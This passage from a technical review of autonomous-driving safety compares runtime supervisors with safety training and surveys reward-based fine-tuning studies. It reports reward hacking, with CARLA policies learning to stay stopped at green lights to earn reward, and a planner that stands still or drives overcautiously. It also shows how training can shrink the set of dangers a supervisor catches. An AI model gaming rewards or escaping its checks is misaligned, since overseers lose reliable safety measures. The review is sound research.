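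Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs, the first failed on 97 tests, and the second, which was right on 99.77% of all tests, failed on 94 of the same 97. As a supervisor for the first, the second could have caught only three of those failures, although multiplying the two failure rates suggests that it would have missed fewer than one. But another program failed on 260 tests, and none of the nine programs from the other university failed on any of them. The failure rates of two programs are therefore a poor guide to how much their failures overlap.

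The students had made the same mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem without copying from each other. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked only whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single application, and that redundancy can still help, though less than independence would predict. A driving model and its supervisor also differ much more than two programs written for the same task. Some researchers have argued that a checker much simpler than the program it checks should make different errors. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, reply that similar intuitions about separately written programs turned out to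 be wrong. They also point out that a checker's coverage, the share of failures it catches, depends on the program it checks, because each program makes different errors.

### How shared difficulty leads to joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains why separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program from a given development process fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

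P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise joint failures are more common than p², even if the developers never communicate.

A driving model and its supervisor come from different processes, so each has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for this case:

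P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two layers tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if they tend to fail in different ones. Suppose that 10% of dangerous situations are hard for the model, and that it fails in 41% of those and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall. Suppose the supervisor has the same failure rates. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 0.25% chance that both fail in a dangerous situation. If the same situations are hard for both, such as rain at night, the true figure is 1.7%, nearly seven times as high. If different situations are hard for each, it is only 0.09%. So a developer can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the layers failed independently, by choosing layers that are weak in different situations.

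Using the formula for a car requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs on the road and how hard it is for each layer. The difficulty functions are also averages over all the programs that a process might have produced, whereas a developer has one trained model and one supervisor. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) more concretely describe each program by its failure set, which contains all the inputs it handles wrongly. A supervised car crashes when it meets a situation that is in both the model's and the supervisor's failure sets. Safety training shrinks the model's failure set, but it makes the supervised car safer only if it shrinks the overlap with the supervisor's.

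It is hard to measure directly how often the two layers fail together, because joint failures are rarer than failures of either layer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems.

### A supervisor simple enough to be perfect

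Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could credibly claim that the complex system will never fail, but the simple one might have no design faults.

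Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. Let pB be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Imperfection is a property of the design, so it does not change from one demand to the next. If pA (the probability that the complex system fails on a demand) and pB (the probability that the simple system is imperfect) are known, a failure of the complex system on one demand is no evidence about whether the simple system is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore at most pA × pB.

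In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and something like a mistaken requirement could undermine both estimates at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of a cause that would defeat both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ C + PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. If C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², which they consider plausible, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the complex system ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the common causes would remain.

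In a car, the driving model would be the complex system and the supervisor the simple one. The formula would then require several things:

- **A possibly perfect supervisor.** Perfection covers the whole supervisor, including its sensors. A supervisor that depends on a neural network to detect pedestrians could hardly qualify.
- **A claim that matches the rule.** A rule that is known to miss some types of crash is certainly imperfect at preventing crashes in general. In that case pB is 1, and the bound is just the model's own failure rate. The formula could still support a narrower claim, for example about hitting stationary obstacles straight ahead.
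- **Few shared parts.** If the supervisor uses the model's cameras or its list of detected objects, an error there can defeat both, and C is large.
- **A safe response.** Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but braking hard on a motorway may not be.

The logic that connects the layers can also make them fail together. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still classed as healthy because it was sending correct commands, although these never reached the pumps.

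False alarms matter more as the model improves. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for total risk, the harm from missed dangers is proportional to how often dangers arise, but the harm from false alarms is not. For example, a supervisor might prevent 90% of a model's crashes but cause one crash per million kilometres by braking unnecessarily. If the model alone would crash 100 times in that distance, the supervisor reduces the total to 11. If safety training had already reduced the model's crashes to one, adding the supervisor would raise the total to 1.1.

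### Dangers that the supervisor can and cannot see

An example with no false alarms shows the effect of overlap most clearly. Suppose a model without safety training gets into 100 dangerous events per million kilometres, each of which ends in a crash unless the supervisor prevents it. The supervisor detects 90 of these events and prevents all 90 crashes, but it cannot detect the other 10. Training A removes 90% of the detectable events and none of the undetectable ones, while Training B removes half of each kind.

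| Model | Visible events | Invisible events | Crashes without supervisor | Crashes with supervisor | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Training A | 9 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 47% |
| Training B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 90% |

Tested without the supervisor, the model with training A crashes 19 times and the model with training B crashes 50 times. With the supervisor, the model with training A crashes 10 times, as often as the untrained model, and the model with training B crashes 5 times. A developer who tested the models only without the supervisor would choose training A and end up with twice as many crashes when the supervisor was running.

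If training removes a fraction a of the visible events and a fraction b of the invisible ones, the model alone crashes 90(1 − a) + 10(1 − b) times, so raising a prevents nine times as many crashes as raising b by the same amount. With the supervisor on, the model crashes 10(1 − b) times, and a has no effect.

Few real supervisors prevent every crash they can detect. If this one prevented a share c of the visible events, the total number of crashes would be 90(1 − a)(1 − c) + 10(1 − b). Training B would then give the safer supervised car only if c were above about 86%. At 80%, training A would lead to 11.8 crashes and training B to 14. So a developer needs to know how reliably the supervisor handles the dangers it was designed for, as well as which dangers it misses. With training A, the supervisor would also have to intervene only 9 times per million kilometres instead of 45, an advantage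 that the crash count doesn't include.

### Overlapping failures in a driving simulator

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this kind of overlap in the CARLA simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive, and saved it at five stages of training. The supervisor, a fixed program with no machine learning, tracked objects ahead with lidar and triggered emergency braking. It shared no sensors with the network.

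Each version of the network drove 2,400 simulated trips without the supervisor, and each trip ended at the destination or the first crash. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the supervisor running. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, so that an earlier false alarm could not change the situation. The table averages their results over four levels of traffic.

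| Training stage | Crashes per km without supervisor | Crashes per km with supervisor | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.256 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.154 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.217 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.206 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.174 | 58% |

From stage 1 to stage 2, crashes fell by more than a third both with and without the supervisor, much as with training B in the example. Between stages 2 and 5, crashes without the supervisor fell by another 31%, but crashes with it rose by 13%. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes the supervisor could prevent, while those the supervisor couldn't prevent became slightly more common. An engineer who measured the supervisor's coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre with the supervisor at stage 5, 39% below the actual rate.

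The result shows that training can make a model safer on its own while making the supervised car less safe, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Terrosi and colleagues trained only one network, and even the best version crashed about every 2.4 km without the supervisor. A mature model may leave a very different mix of dangers. The extra training was also general driving practice, not safety training aimed at particular manoeuvres. Overall, training from stage 1 to stage 5 did make the supervised car safer, with about a third fewer crashes.

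Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the model and supervisor together after every change to the model. This removes most of the testing effort that developers would save by multiplying the two layers' failure rates. Using a separate sensor is not enough to avoid this, because the supervisor's coverage can change whenever the model starts making different mistakes.

### One rule as both training reward and runtime check

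A developer can use the same rule to train the model and to supervise it. For instance, the training reward may penalize a time-to-collision (TTC) below two seconds, and the supervisor may brake at the same threshold. If both calculate TTC from the same information, training targets exactly the events that the supervisor can detect, as training A does. The supervisor will intervene less, which makes the ride smoother. But the supervised car will crash less only if the training prevents some events in which the supervisor would have braked too late, or if it also teaches the model to avoid other dangers.

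Popov and Strigini use the term "partial checker" for a checker whose specification leaves out some errors to keep it simple, so even a flawless implementation misses them. A TTC rule is a partial checker because it ignores tailgating at equal speed. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s with a gap of five metres, suppose the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard 0.3 seconds later. The gap shrinks by six metres, so they collide. A reward for progress and high TTC does not discourage such tailgating, and may even encourage it if following closely saves time. Invisible events could then increase in number, as crashes that got past the supervisor did between stages 2 and 5 in CARLA.

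The overlap may be smaller in practice. In simulation, the reward can use the true position of every pedestrian, while on the road the supervisor has to rely on its sensors. The supervisor's detector might miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, but the reward would still have taken such pedestrians into account during training. As long as the model can see them in its own camera images, it can learn to avoid them, so training with the same rule can prevent dangerous events that the supervisor would miss. A model might also increase its TTC reward by driving more slowly in general, which would help with dangers that TTC does not measure.

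Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a related case, in which developers test and correct redundant programs. Each program becomes more reliable, but the programs may become less diverse, which would offset part of the gain. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a model on its supervisor's alerts would reduce the supervisor's coverage further, but they did not test this. An experiment could train one model with a TTC reward and another with a different safety reward, put both behind the same TTC supervisor and compare their crash rates.

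A developer can use simulation to find crashes that the supervisor fails to prevent, then include more of them in training. This aims for the negative covariance in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, with the model performing best in the situations the supervisor handles worst. A time-to-collision (TTC) reward can still be worth adding to reduce interventions, but fewer low-TTC events would not be evidence that the supervised car had become safer.

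### External guardrails or safety built into the model

Researchers also disagree about where safety should come from. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots run by large pretrained models need an external guardrail, meaning a runtime supervisor that no command can bypass. Training can make a model behave better, but without a guardrail, nothing prevents the action if the model meets a new hazard and chooses wrongly. Training data also contain few catastrophic failures. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes a similar case about conversational systems in therapy and schools. Training examples cover only a tiny part of the possible interactions, so the assurance they provide is statistical.

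This is a good reason to have a supervisor, but it doesn't show that one is enough. A guardrail that no command can bypass may still approve a dangerous command. In the earlier example, the supervisor checks every action and ten crashes still happen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that physical safety filters depend on someone having defined the unsafe states in advance, so they propose a second gate that checks whether a plan makes sense in context. On the road, such a gate might have to recognize that a child could be behind a ball rolling into the street. That probably requires another large model, and Kim and colleagues concede that large models from different sources may share training data and design choices, and so may make the same errors. It also becomes harder to argue that a guardrail is simple enough to be perfect as it recognizes more kinds of danger.

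Kim and colleagues respond to the opposing view that safe behaviour should come from the model itself. One argument for that view is that external rules cover only dangers that someone foresaw, and rules based on worst-case assumptions about other drivers can forbid a lane change that would have avoided a crash. Another is that supervision can take time. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robot safety, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a delay of milliseconds can make a correct decision useless. A car at 20 m/s travels four metres during a 0.2-second check.

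The best reply to the charge that guardrails are crude is that their parts can coordinate. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In their design, the gate that checks plans lets the robot continue if the gate that controls movement can keep the pan a metre from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 metres. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure how well it works. Ramnauth and colleagues note that safety training can also cause excessive caution, by making language models refuse harmless requests.

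Defenders of guardrails can add that engineers can inspect a simple supervisor and prove properties of it, whereas road tests cannot show in advance that a trained model is safe enough. Kim and colleagues want guardrails that developers can verify and update independently of the model. But the CARLA results show that verifying a supervisor by itself does not establish how many of a particular model's crashes it will prevent. This is also the best reply for those who want safety in the model, because the crashes that remain once a supervisor is in place are the ones it could not prevent, and only the model can avoid them unless someone improves the supervisor.

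Two of Kim and colleagues' recommendations conflict. They say that a guardrail should avoid sharing the model's errors by having different training objectives and sharing as little data with it as possible. But they also want models to learn not to propose actions that the guardrail will reject, which makes the guardrail's rule part of the model's training objective. The example with training A suggests that this overlap need not cause extra crashes, since the supervised car still crashes 10 times. The danger is that the developer sees the model's own crashes fall from 100 to 19 and stops there, without training the model on the 10 crashes that the guardrail misses.

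## Experiments on safety training alone

Most experiments on safety training involve no supervisor. They compare a driving model before and after the training, which measures S(1,0) − S(0,0), the benefit to an unsupervised car. In an early example, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo used RL to fine-tune an imitation-trained policy in a simulator built from recorded drives, to help it handle difficult situations better. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried many other training signals, and nearly all report higher benchmark scores. But the training reward is often the test score itself, and a total score can rise while collisions become more common.

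Yang and colleagues divide the methods into four families: preference optimization, RL fine-tuning, distillation, and test-time refinement. In distillation, a stronger model or planner supplies the right action, as the expert does in DAgger. In test-time refinement, the model proposes several paths and a scorer picks one. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to a runtime layer than to safety training, and the scorer cannot pick a safe path if the model never proposes one.

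### A rule-based reward: Plan-R1

In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that builds its path from half-second movements, choosing each from 1,024 possibilities much as a language model chooses words. It takes a map and the positions of other road users as input, not camera images. The researchers first trained it to imitate a million recorded situations from nuPlan. Human drivers were speeding in over 10% of the nuPlan training scenes, so imitation alone also teaches speeding.

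They then fine-tuned the planner with RL on 100,000 scenarios. A frozen copy of the imitation model predicted how other road users would respond to each path. The reward for a path is

R = (safety conditions) × (weighted sum of softer goals)

The safety conditions are staying in the drivable area, not hitting a moving road user and not hitting a fixed obstacle. Each counts as 1 if the path meets it and 0 if not, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero. The softer goals are time-to-collision (weight 5), comfort (2), keeping to the speed limit (2) and progress (1). On paper, comfort and progress therefore cannot make up for a crash.

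Ordinary GRPO undermines this priority. It converts the reward of each path in a group (four per scene in this case) into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages the path. Tang and colleagues changed only the denominator:

GRPO: advantage = (R − μ) / σ

Variance-decoupled GRPO (VD-GRPO): advantage = (R − μ) / c

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and c is set to 0.1 for all groups.

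In a simplified example with one reward per path, three of the four paths in a scene earn 0.9 and the fourth earns 0 because it ends in a crash. In a second scene, all four paths are safe, and three earn 0.9 while the fourth earns 0.88 because it makes 20% less progress.

| Worst path in the group | R − μ | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under VD-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | −0.675 | −1.73 | −6.75 |
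| Makes 20% less progress | −0.015 | −1.73 | −0.15 |

GRPO divides each difference in reward by the spread within its group, so it discourages the slow path as strongly as the crash. Because most groups contain no safety violation, small differences in comfort and progress dominate the training. VD-GRPO discourages the crash 45 times as strongly as the slow path.

The closed-loop results on nuPlan's Test14-random scenarios fit this explanation. Higher is better throughout.

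| Training | Total, non-reactive traffic | Total, reactive traffic | Collisions | TTC | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.61 | 82.81 | 94.83 | 90.04 | 94.64 | 91.64 |
| + GRPO | 88.65 | 88.35 | 93.87 | 91.57 | 96.93 | 94.11 |
| + VD-GRPO | 91.23 | 90.04 | 97.32 | 95.02 | 97.32 | 91.94 |

Ordinary GRPO raised both totals but lowered the collision score from 94.83 to 93.87. VD-GRPO raised the collision score to 97.32, with a smaller gain in progress than ordinary GRPO. It also reduced the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7% during training.

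The differences in collisions are based on few events. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test set has 261 scenarios, so the fall under GRPO is about 2.5 scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the rise from GRPO to VD-GRPO is nine. Tang and colleagues report no error bars. Their better evidence for the mechanism is that, under GRPO, the advantages in unsafe groups were mostly no larger than in safe groups.

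They also retrained the planner with parts of the reward missing. Without the progress term, the planner had the highest collision score of all, 97.70, but its progress score fell to 68.95 because it tended to stand still or drive too cautiously.

*HAD* (2026) dealt with the dilution of safety signals differently, by handling each metric in the reward separately instead of rewarding only their total. This raised the score on an extended version of PDMS from 87.8 to 88.6. The collision component rose from 97.9 to 98.2, and progress fell slightly.

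### Preference pairs of human-like paths

Imitation loss penalizes errors equally in every direction. If a human driver brakes hard behind a stopped car, a path that ends two metres further forward may hit that car, while one that ends two metres short is safe, but both receive the same loss. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed the preference pairs in *DriveDPO* to correct this.

Their model takes camera and lidar data and gives a probability to each of 8,192 fixed paths, which the researchers obtained by clustering human drives. In the first stage of training, the target probability of a path depends both on how close it is to the human's path and on its PDMS, which NAVSIM calculates as

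PDMS = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

The second stage is DPO. For each scene the model samples 1,024 paths, and the one with the best combined score becomes the preferred path. Shang and colleagues reject the path closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the model has to learn to tell safe human-like paths from unsafe ones. Rejecting the path with the worst score would be simpler, but such pairs are too easy to teach the model much.

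| Training | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with the simplest pairs | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with human-like risky paths | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

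DPO added 1.2 points, much less than the 6.3 points from adding the rule-based score to the first stage. Its gain depended on the choice of rejected path, and the simplest pairs added only 0.5. The second row is another case where the total score rose but safety got worse. Training on rules alone scored almost five points higher than imitation alone, yet the points lost to collisions nearly doubled, from 2.4 to 4.7. The model made more progress and stayed on the road better, which outweighed the extra collisions in the total.

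Shang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Their model had a driving score of 62.02 and finished 30.62% of the routes in time and without a traffic violation. The best of the older models in their comparison scored 59.90 and finished 30.00%, about one route fewer. They did not test the model without DPO on Bench2Drive, so the result does not show whether preference training helps once a car's errors can build up.

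### Near misses as negative examples

Recordings of human driving include moments when the driver came too close to someone, and imitation trains a model to copy them. Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) used these moments as negative examples in *SafeAlign-VLA*. They labelled a recorded path negative if time-to-collision fell below two seconds at any point in the next four seconds. They took the two-second threshold from forward-collision warnings. About 35,000 of NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples were negative by this rule.

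Each negative path needs a safe counterpart that shows what the driver should have done. The researchers generated alternatives that follow the same lane with different acceleration and braking, and kept the one with the highest PDMS. Because the counterparts stay in the same lane, they can teach the model to slow down or wait, but not to steer around a danger.

In the first stage of training, a VLA model learns from ordinary driving. It then also receives negative paths, each with a written analysis of what went wrong, and has to produce the safe counterpart. The second stage is RL, in which the model's sampled paths are compared with each other, as in GRPO. The update pulls the model towards the safe path and pushes it away from the negative one until they are a set distance apart. If none of the samples is good enough, the model gets an analysis of its worst attempt and tries again.

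| Training | Collisions | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.2 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| + counterfactual pairs | 98.8 | 98.4 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| + ordinary GRPO | 98.4 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.5 |
| + safe and negative paths in GRPO, with feedback | 98.6 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 89.1 |

As with Plan-R1, ordinary GRPO raised the total score but made the model less safe, here undoing most of the gain in TTC. NAVSIM has about 12,000 test samples, so a fall of 2.3 points is far too large to come from the choice of test scenes, but Tian and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs. The collision score was highest before any RL.

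They also tested the model on DeepAccident, a set of simulated accident scenes from CARLA. Its planned paths led to a collision in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for the best of five general vision-language models. The comparison does not include a version of the model trained without the negative examples, so other parts of the training may explain some of the difference. Both tests are open-loop, so neither shows whether the model could recover from its own errors.

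The components of the score also indicate which dangers the training removed, which matters for a car with a supervisor. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the points lost to low TTC fell by 60% (from 4.8 to 1.9), but the points lost to collisions fell by only 22% (from 1.8 to 1.4). This pattern is expected from a TTC-based training signal. As with training A in the earlier example, a TTC supervisor would intervene much less often, but most of the collisions would remain. For Plan-R1, both losses fell by about half. In the DPO stage of DriveDPO, losses to collisions fell by 29% and losses to low TTC by 19%. None of these experiments recorded whether a supervisor could have prevented the remaining collisions.

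Human takeovers are another source of negative examples, which a later section covers with methods that join training and supervision.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes, and forgetting

A model can also learn from the errors it makes in closed-loop driving. Gong and colleagues let a planner drive in nuPlan and looked for collisions, departures from the road, near misses and moments when it disagreed sharply with the human driver. A crash often results from a decision made seconds earlier, so they went back as far as four seconds before each failure. At each moment, they checked whether any of the planner's 4,096 possible paths was still safe. If so, they used the best paths as training targets, and if not, they discarded the moment. They then retrained the planner and repeated the process.

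The planner's overall score on nuPlan's 272 hardest test scenarios rose from 60.67 to 83.52 in five rounds. In the first round, the collision score rose by 16 points while the progress score fell by 20. Part of the safety gain came from more hesitant driving, and the planner recovered its progress in the later rounds. Between rounds three and five, the overall score rose by 2.8 points, but the collision score fell from 94.85 to 93.20.

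The main limitation is that Gong and colleagues tested the planner on the same scenarios they trained it on. The experiment shows that a planner can learn to avoid particular mistakes, but not that it will avoid similar ones elsewhere. Plain fine-tuning on human drives through these scenarios raised the score by only 0.12 points, so the gain came from the corrections. The planner also improved when the other vehicles reacted to it, which they had not done in training.

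Their study is also one of the few with evidence on forgetting. When they trained the planner only on the newest corrections in each round, its score climbed to 79.51 in round four, then dropped to 76.17 in round five. A method that used the recorded human path as the target peaked at 67.34 in round two and fell to 63.58. Mixing in stored corrections from earlier rounds prevented the decline. Gong and colleagues attribute the drops to forgetting, but they did not check whether previously corrected mistakes came back.

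Plan-R1 guards against forgetting by penalizing the planner for moving away from the imitation model. Tang and colleagues found that too weak a penalty let the planner stray and generalize worse, while too strong a penalty kept it from becoming safer. A developer who adds safety training to a car with a runtime supervisor also risks making the model forget how to handle something the supervisor does not check, in which case nothing would make up for the loss.

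### Rewards that a policy can exploit

An RL policy learns whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the designer intended. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed a clear case in *CaRL*. They trained policies from scratch in CARLA, giving them the true positions of surrounding objects, rather than safety-training an existing model, but the problem can arise with any reward.

A popular reward from Roach, an earlier system, adds up terms for the right speed, position and heading. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns reward at every moment. Red lights last much longer than green ones in CARLA, and some policies learned to stay stopped at green lights to collect more reward during the next red. In most training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

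Jaeger and colleagues replaced the summed reward with a simpler one. A policy earns reward only for the share of the route it covers, so waiting earns nothing. The reward is reduced by a factor while the policy is speeding or breaking another soft rule, and a collision ends the drive. With 1,024 samples in each training update, the driving score was 38 with this reward and 2 with the Roach reward. After 300 million training steps instead of 10 million, the score with the simpler reward reached 64.

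The researchers also repeated most experiments with five random starting points. With Roach's original settings, the average driving score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs. Scores probably vary less when fine-tuning starts from a model that already drives well. Still, some of a one- or two-point gain reported from a single run may be luck.

Designers can sometimes find loopholes in a score before training a model on it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identified two in a Waymo benchmark that scores a planned path by its closeness to paths that human raters have judged. The score checks the path only at three and five seconds, so the path could stray between those times. It also counts only the closest match among up to three rated paths, so a model could learn to match whichever is easiest. For training, the researchers checked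 the path at every second and combined all the rated paths, giving more weight to those the raters preferred. They kept the original score for testing.

### When the reward is also the test score

Shang and colleagues trained and tested on PDMS, as did Tian and colleagues. The Plan-R1 reward uses much the same terms as the nuPlan score. The gains still matter, since collisions and departures from the road are dangerous however they are measured. But if the score leaves out a danger, neither the training nor the test will reveal it. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS cannot capture every risk in complex traffic.

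| Study | Reward resembles test score? | Closed-loop test? | Unfamiliar places? | Uncertainty reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Altered scenes only | No |
| Shang and colleagues | Yes, on NAVSIM | Yes, but not for the model without DPO | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes, on NAVSIM | No | No | No |
| Gong and colleagues | Largely | Yes | No, trained on the test scenarios | No |
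| Jaeger and colleagues | Yes, by design | Yes | No | Yes |

Results that Yang and colleagues collected from many studies suggest that a model's NAVSIM score, or PDMS, is a poor predictor of its closed-loop driving. Three of the models in their tables have both a PDMS and a Bench2Drive result. EvaDrive has a PDMS of 94.9, just above the 94.8 of human drivers, but it completed only 40% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation. DriveDPO has a PDMS of 90.0 and completed 31%. AutoVLA has the lowest PDMS, 89.1, but completed the most routes, 58%. This is weak evidence, because the three models differ in many ways and developers often train a separate version for each benchmark.

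*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapted published driving models to real vehicles, provides more direct evidence. Training on a reward for the planned path raised the open-loop score but failed in closed loop. The planner's speed was off by 0.64 m/s after imitation training and by 0.70 m/s after the reward training, and in closed-loop driving the car repeats this error each time it replans. A second method, which also took into account how the car's state changes as it carries out a plan, had a closed-loop success rate of 95.2%, compared with 82.2% for the published model.

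A gain is more convincing when the model is tested on a different measure from the one used as its reward. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a neural network to predict the PDMS of a path and used those predictions as the reward. The model's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, although it had not trained on that score directly. A reward calculated from the actual rules worked even better.

### Harder and unfamiliar scenes

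Safety training matters most in situations that are rare in the recordings, and there the evidence is thin. Tang and colleagues tested Plan-R1 on interPlan, which takes nuPlan scenes and adds or removes road users, inserts obstacles or changes the destination. Plan-R1 scored 56.64, far below its results on ordinary nuPlan scenes. PLUTO, a planner trained only by imitation, scored 57.74, although Plan-R1 had beaten it by almost ten points in reactive traffic on nuPlan's main validation set. Tang and colleagues point out that PLUTO's training included similar alterations of scenes, which gave it an advantage. They did not test their own planner without RL, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of safety training carried over. (These scores are all without rule-based post-processing, which a later section covers.)

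Harder tests also separate models that score almost the same on easier ones. Yang and colleagues list PDMS scores of 90.3 for SpanVLA and 90.4 for EponaV2. On navhard, a difficult set of scenes in the second version of NAVSIM, SpanVLA scores 40.1 and EponaV2 scores 52.0.

More data on dangerous events is not always enough to improve a driving model. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a collision dataset, and its performance got slightly worse in closed-loop tests on validation routes in CARLA's Town 13. When the model also received an estimate of collision risk from a separate network, its driving score rose by 14% and its infraction score by 19% compared with the original model. The model seems to have needed a clearer signal of when danger was building up, and an estimator without the training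 step that sharpened its timing made performance worse. *Causal Scene Narration*, which the section on combined experiments covers, tested preference training in towns that were not in its model's training data.

Gains can also be small across a broad set of situations. In *DriveAnchor* (2026), reward fine-tuning produced a net gain of 215 passes in 21,082 closed-loop cases, or about one percentage point. A change of that size would be hard to detect in a test with 261 scenarios. It could still be valuable if the extra passes would otherwise have been crashes, but the net figure may also include new failures in cases the model used to pass.

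### Tests on real vehicles

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the VLA model ReCogDrive in a full-size car without further training on real roads. The model controlled the car's speed in five trials in which a hazard emerged. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to avoid a possible collision. The original model had one safe passage, compared with four after open-loop post-training and two after closed-loop post-training.

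With so few trials, the improvement from one to four is weak evidence that the training helped. If it had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in ten. But tests on camera recordings from the car also support an improvement. The share of plans without a collision in the critical phase rose from 78% to 99% after open-loop training, but was only 65% after closed-loop training. The researchers suggest that closed-loop training put too much emphasis on the first point of the planned path and too little on the rest. Closed-loop training lets errors build up, which is supposed to prepare a model better for the road, but this result suggests that the details of the method can matter more.

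*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) used Plan-R1 as the base planner for a small electric vehicle. Reward training raised one simulation measure from 0.8% to 81.4%, but the planner failed on the real vehicle. A stricter simulation measure had stayed at zero, which was some warning of the failure. A different version, trained with DPO on human-ranked pairs, passed its validation on the vehicle in April 2026.

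Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in simulation in *RAD-2*, with 56% fewer collisions than strong planners trained by imitation. For real traffic, they report only that the ride felt safer and smoother. In their system, one network proposes paths and a second, trained by RL, picks the one to drive, so part of what the training added is a runtime check, similar to a supervisor. Both networks use the same detected road users and map, so they may miss the same hazards.

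## Experiments on runtime supervisors alone

Experiments on supervisors keep the driving model fixed and add a supervisor that checks its plans. If the supervisor can take over the car, the experiment measures S(0,1) − S(0,0), the benefit of a supervisor to a model without safety training. Many studies test only the monitor, the part of a supervisor that decides whether a plan is dangerous, and its alarms don't trigger any action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) still lists runtime safety assurance among the field's open problems.

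### Predicted collisions

The most direct check is to predict where every road user will be in the next few seconds and look for overlaps. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a supervisor that does this to three driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, all trained on recordings of the same expert program in CARLA.

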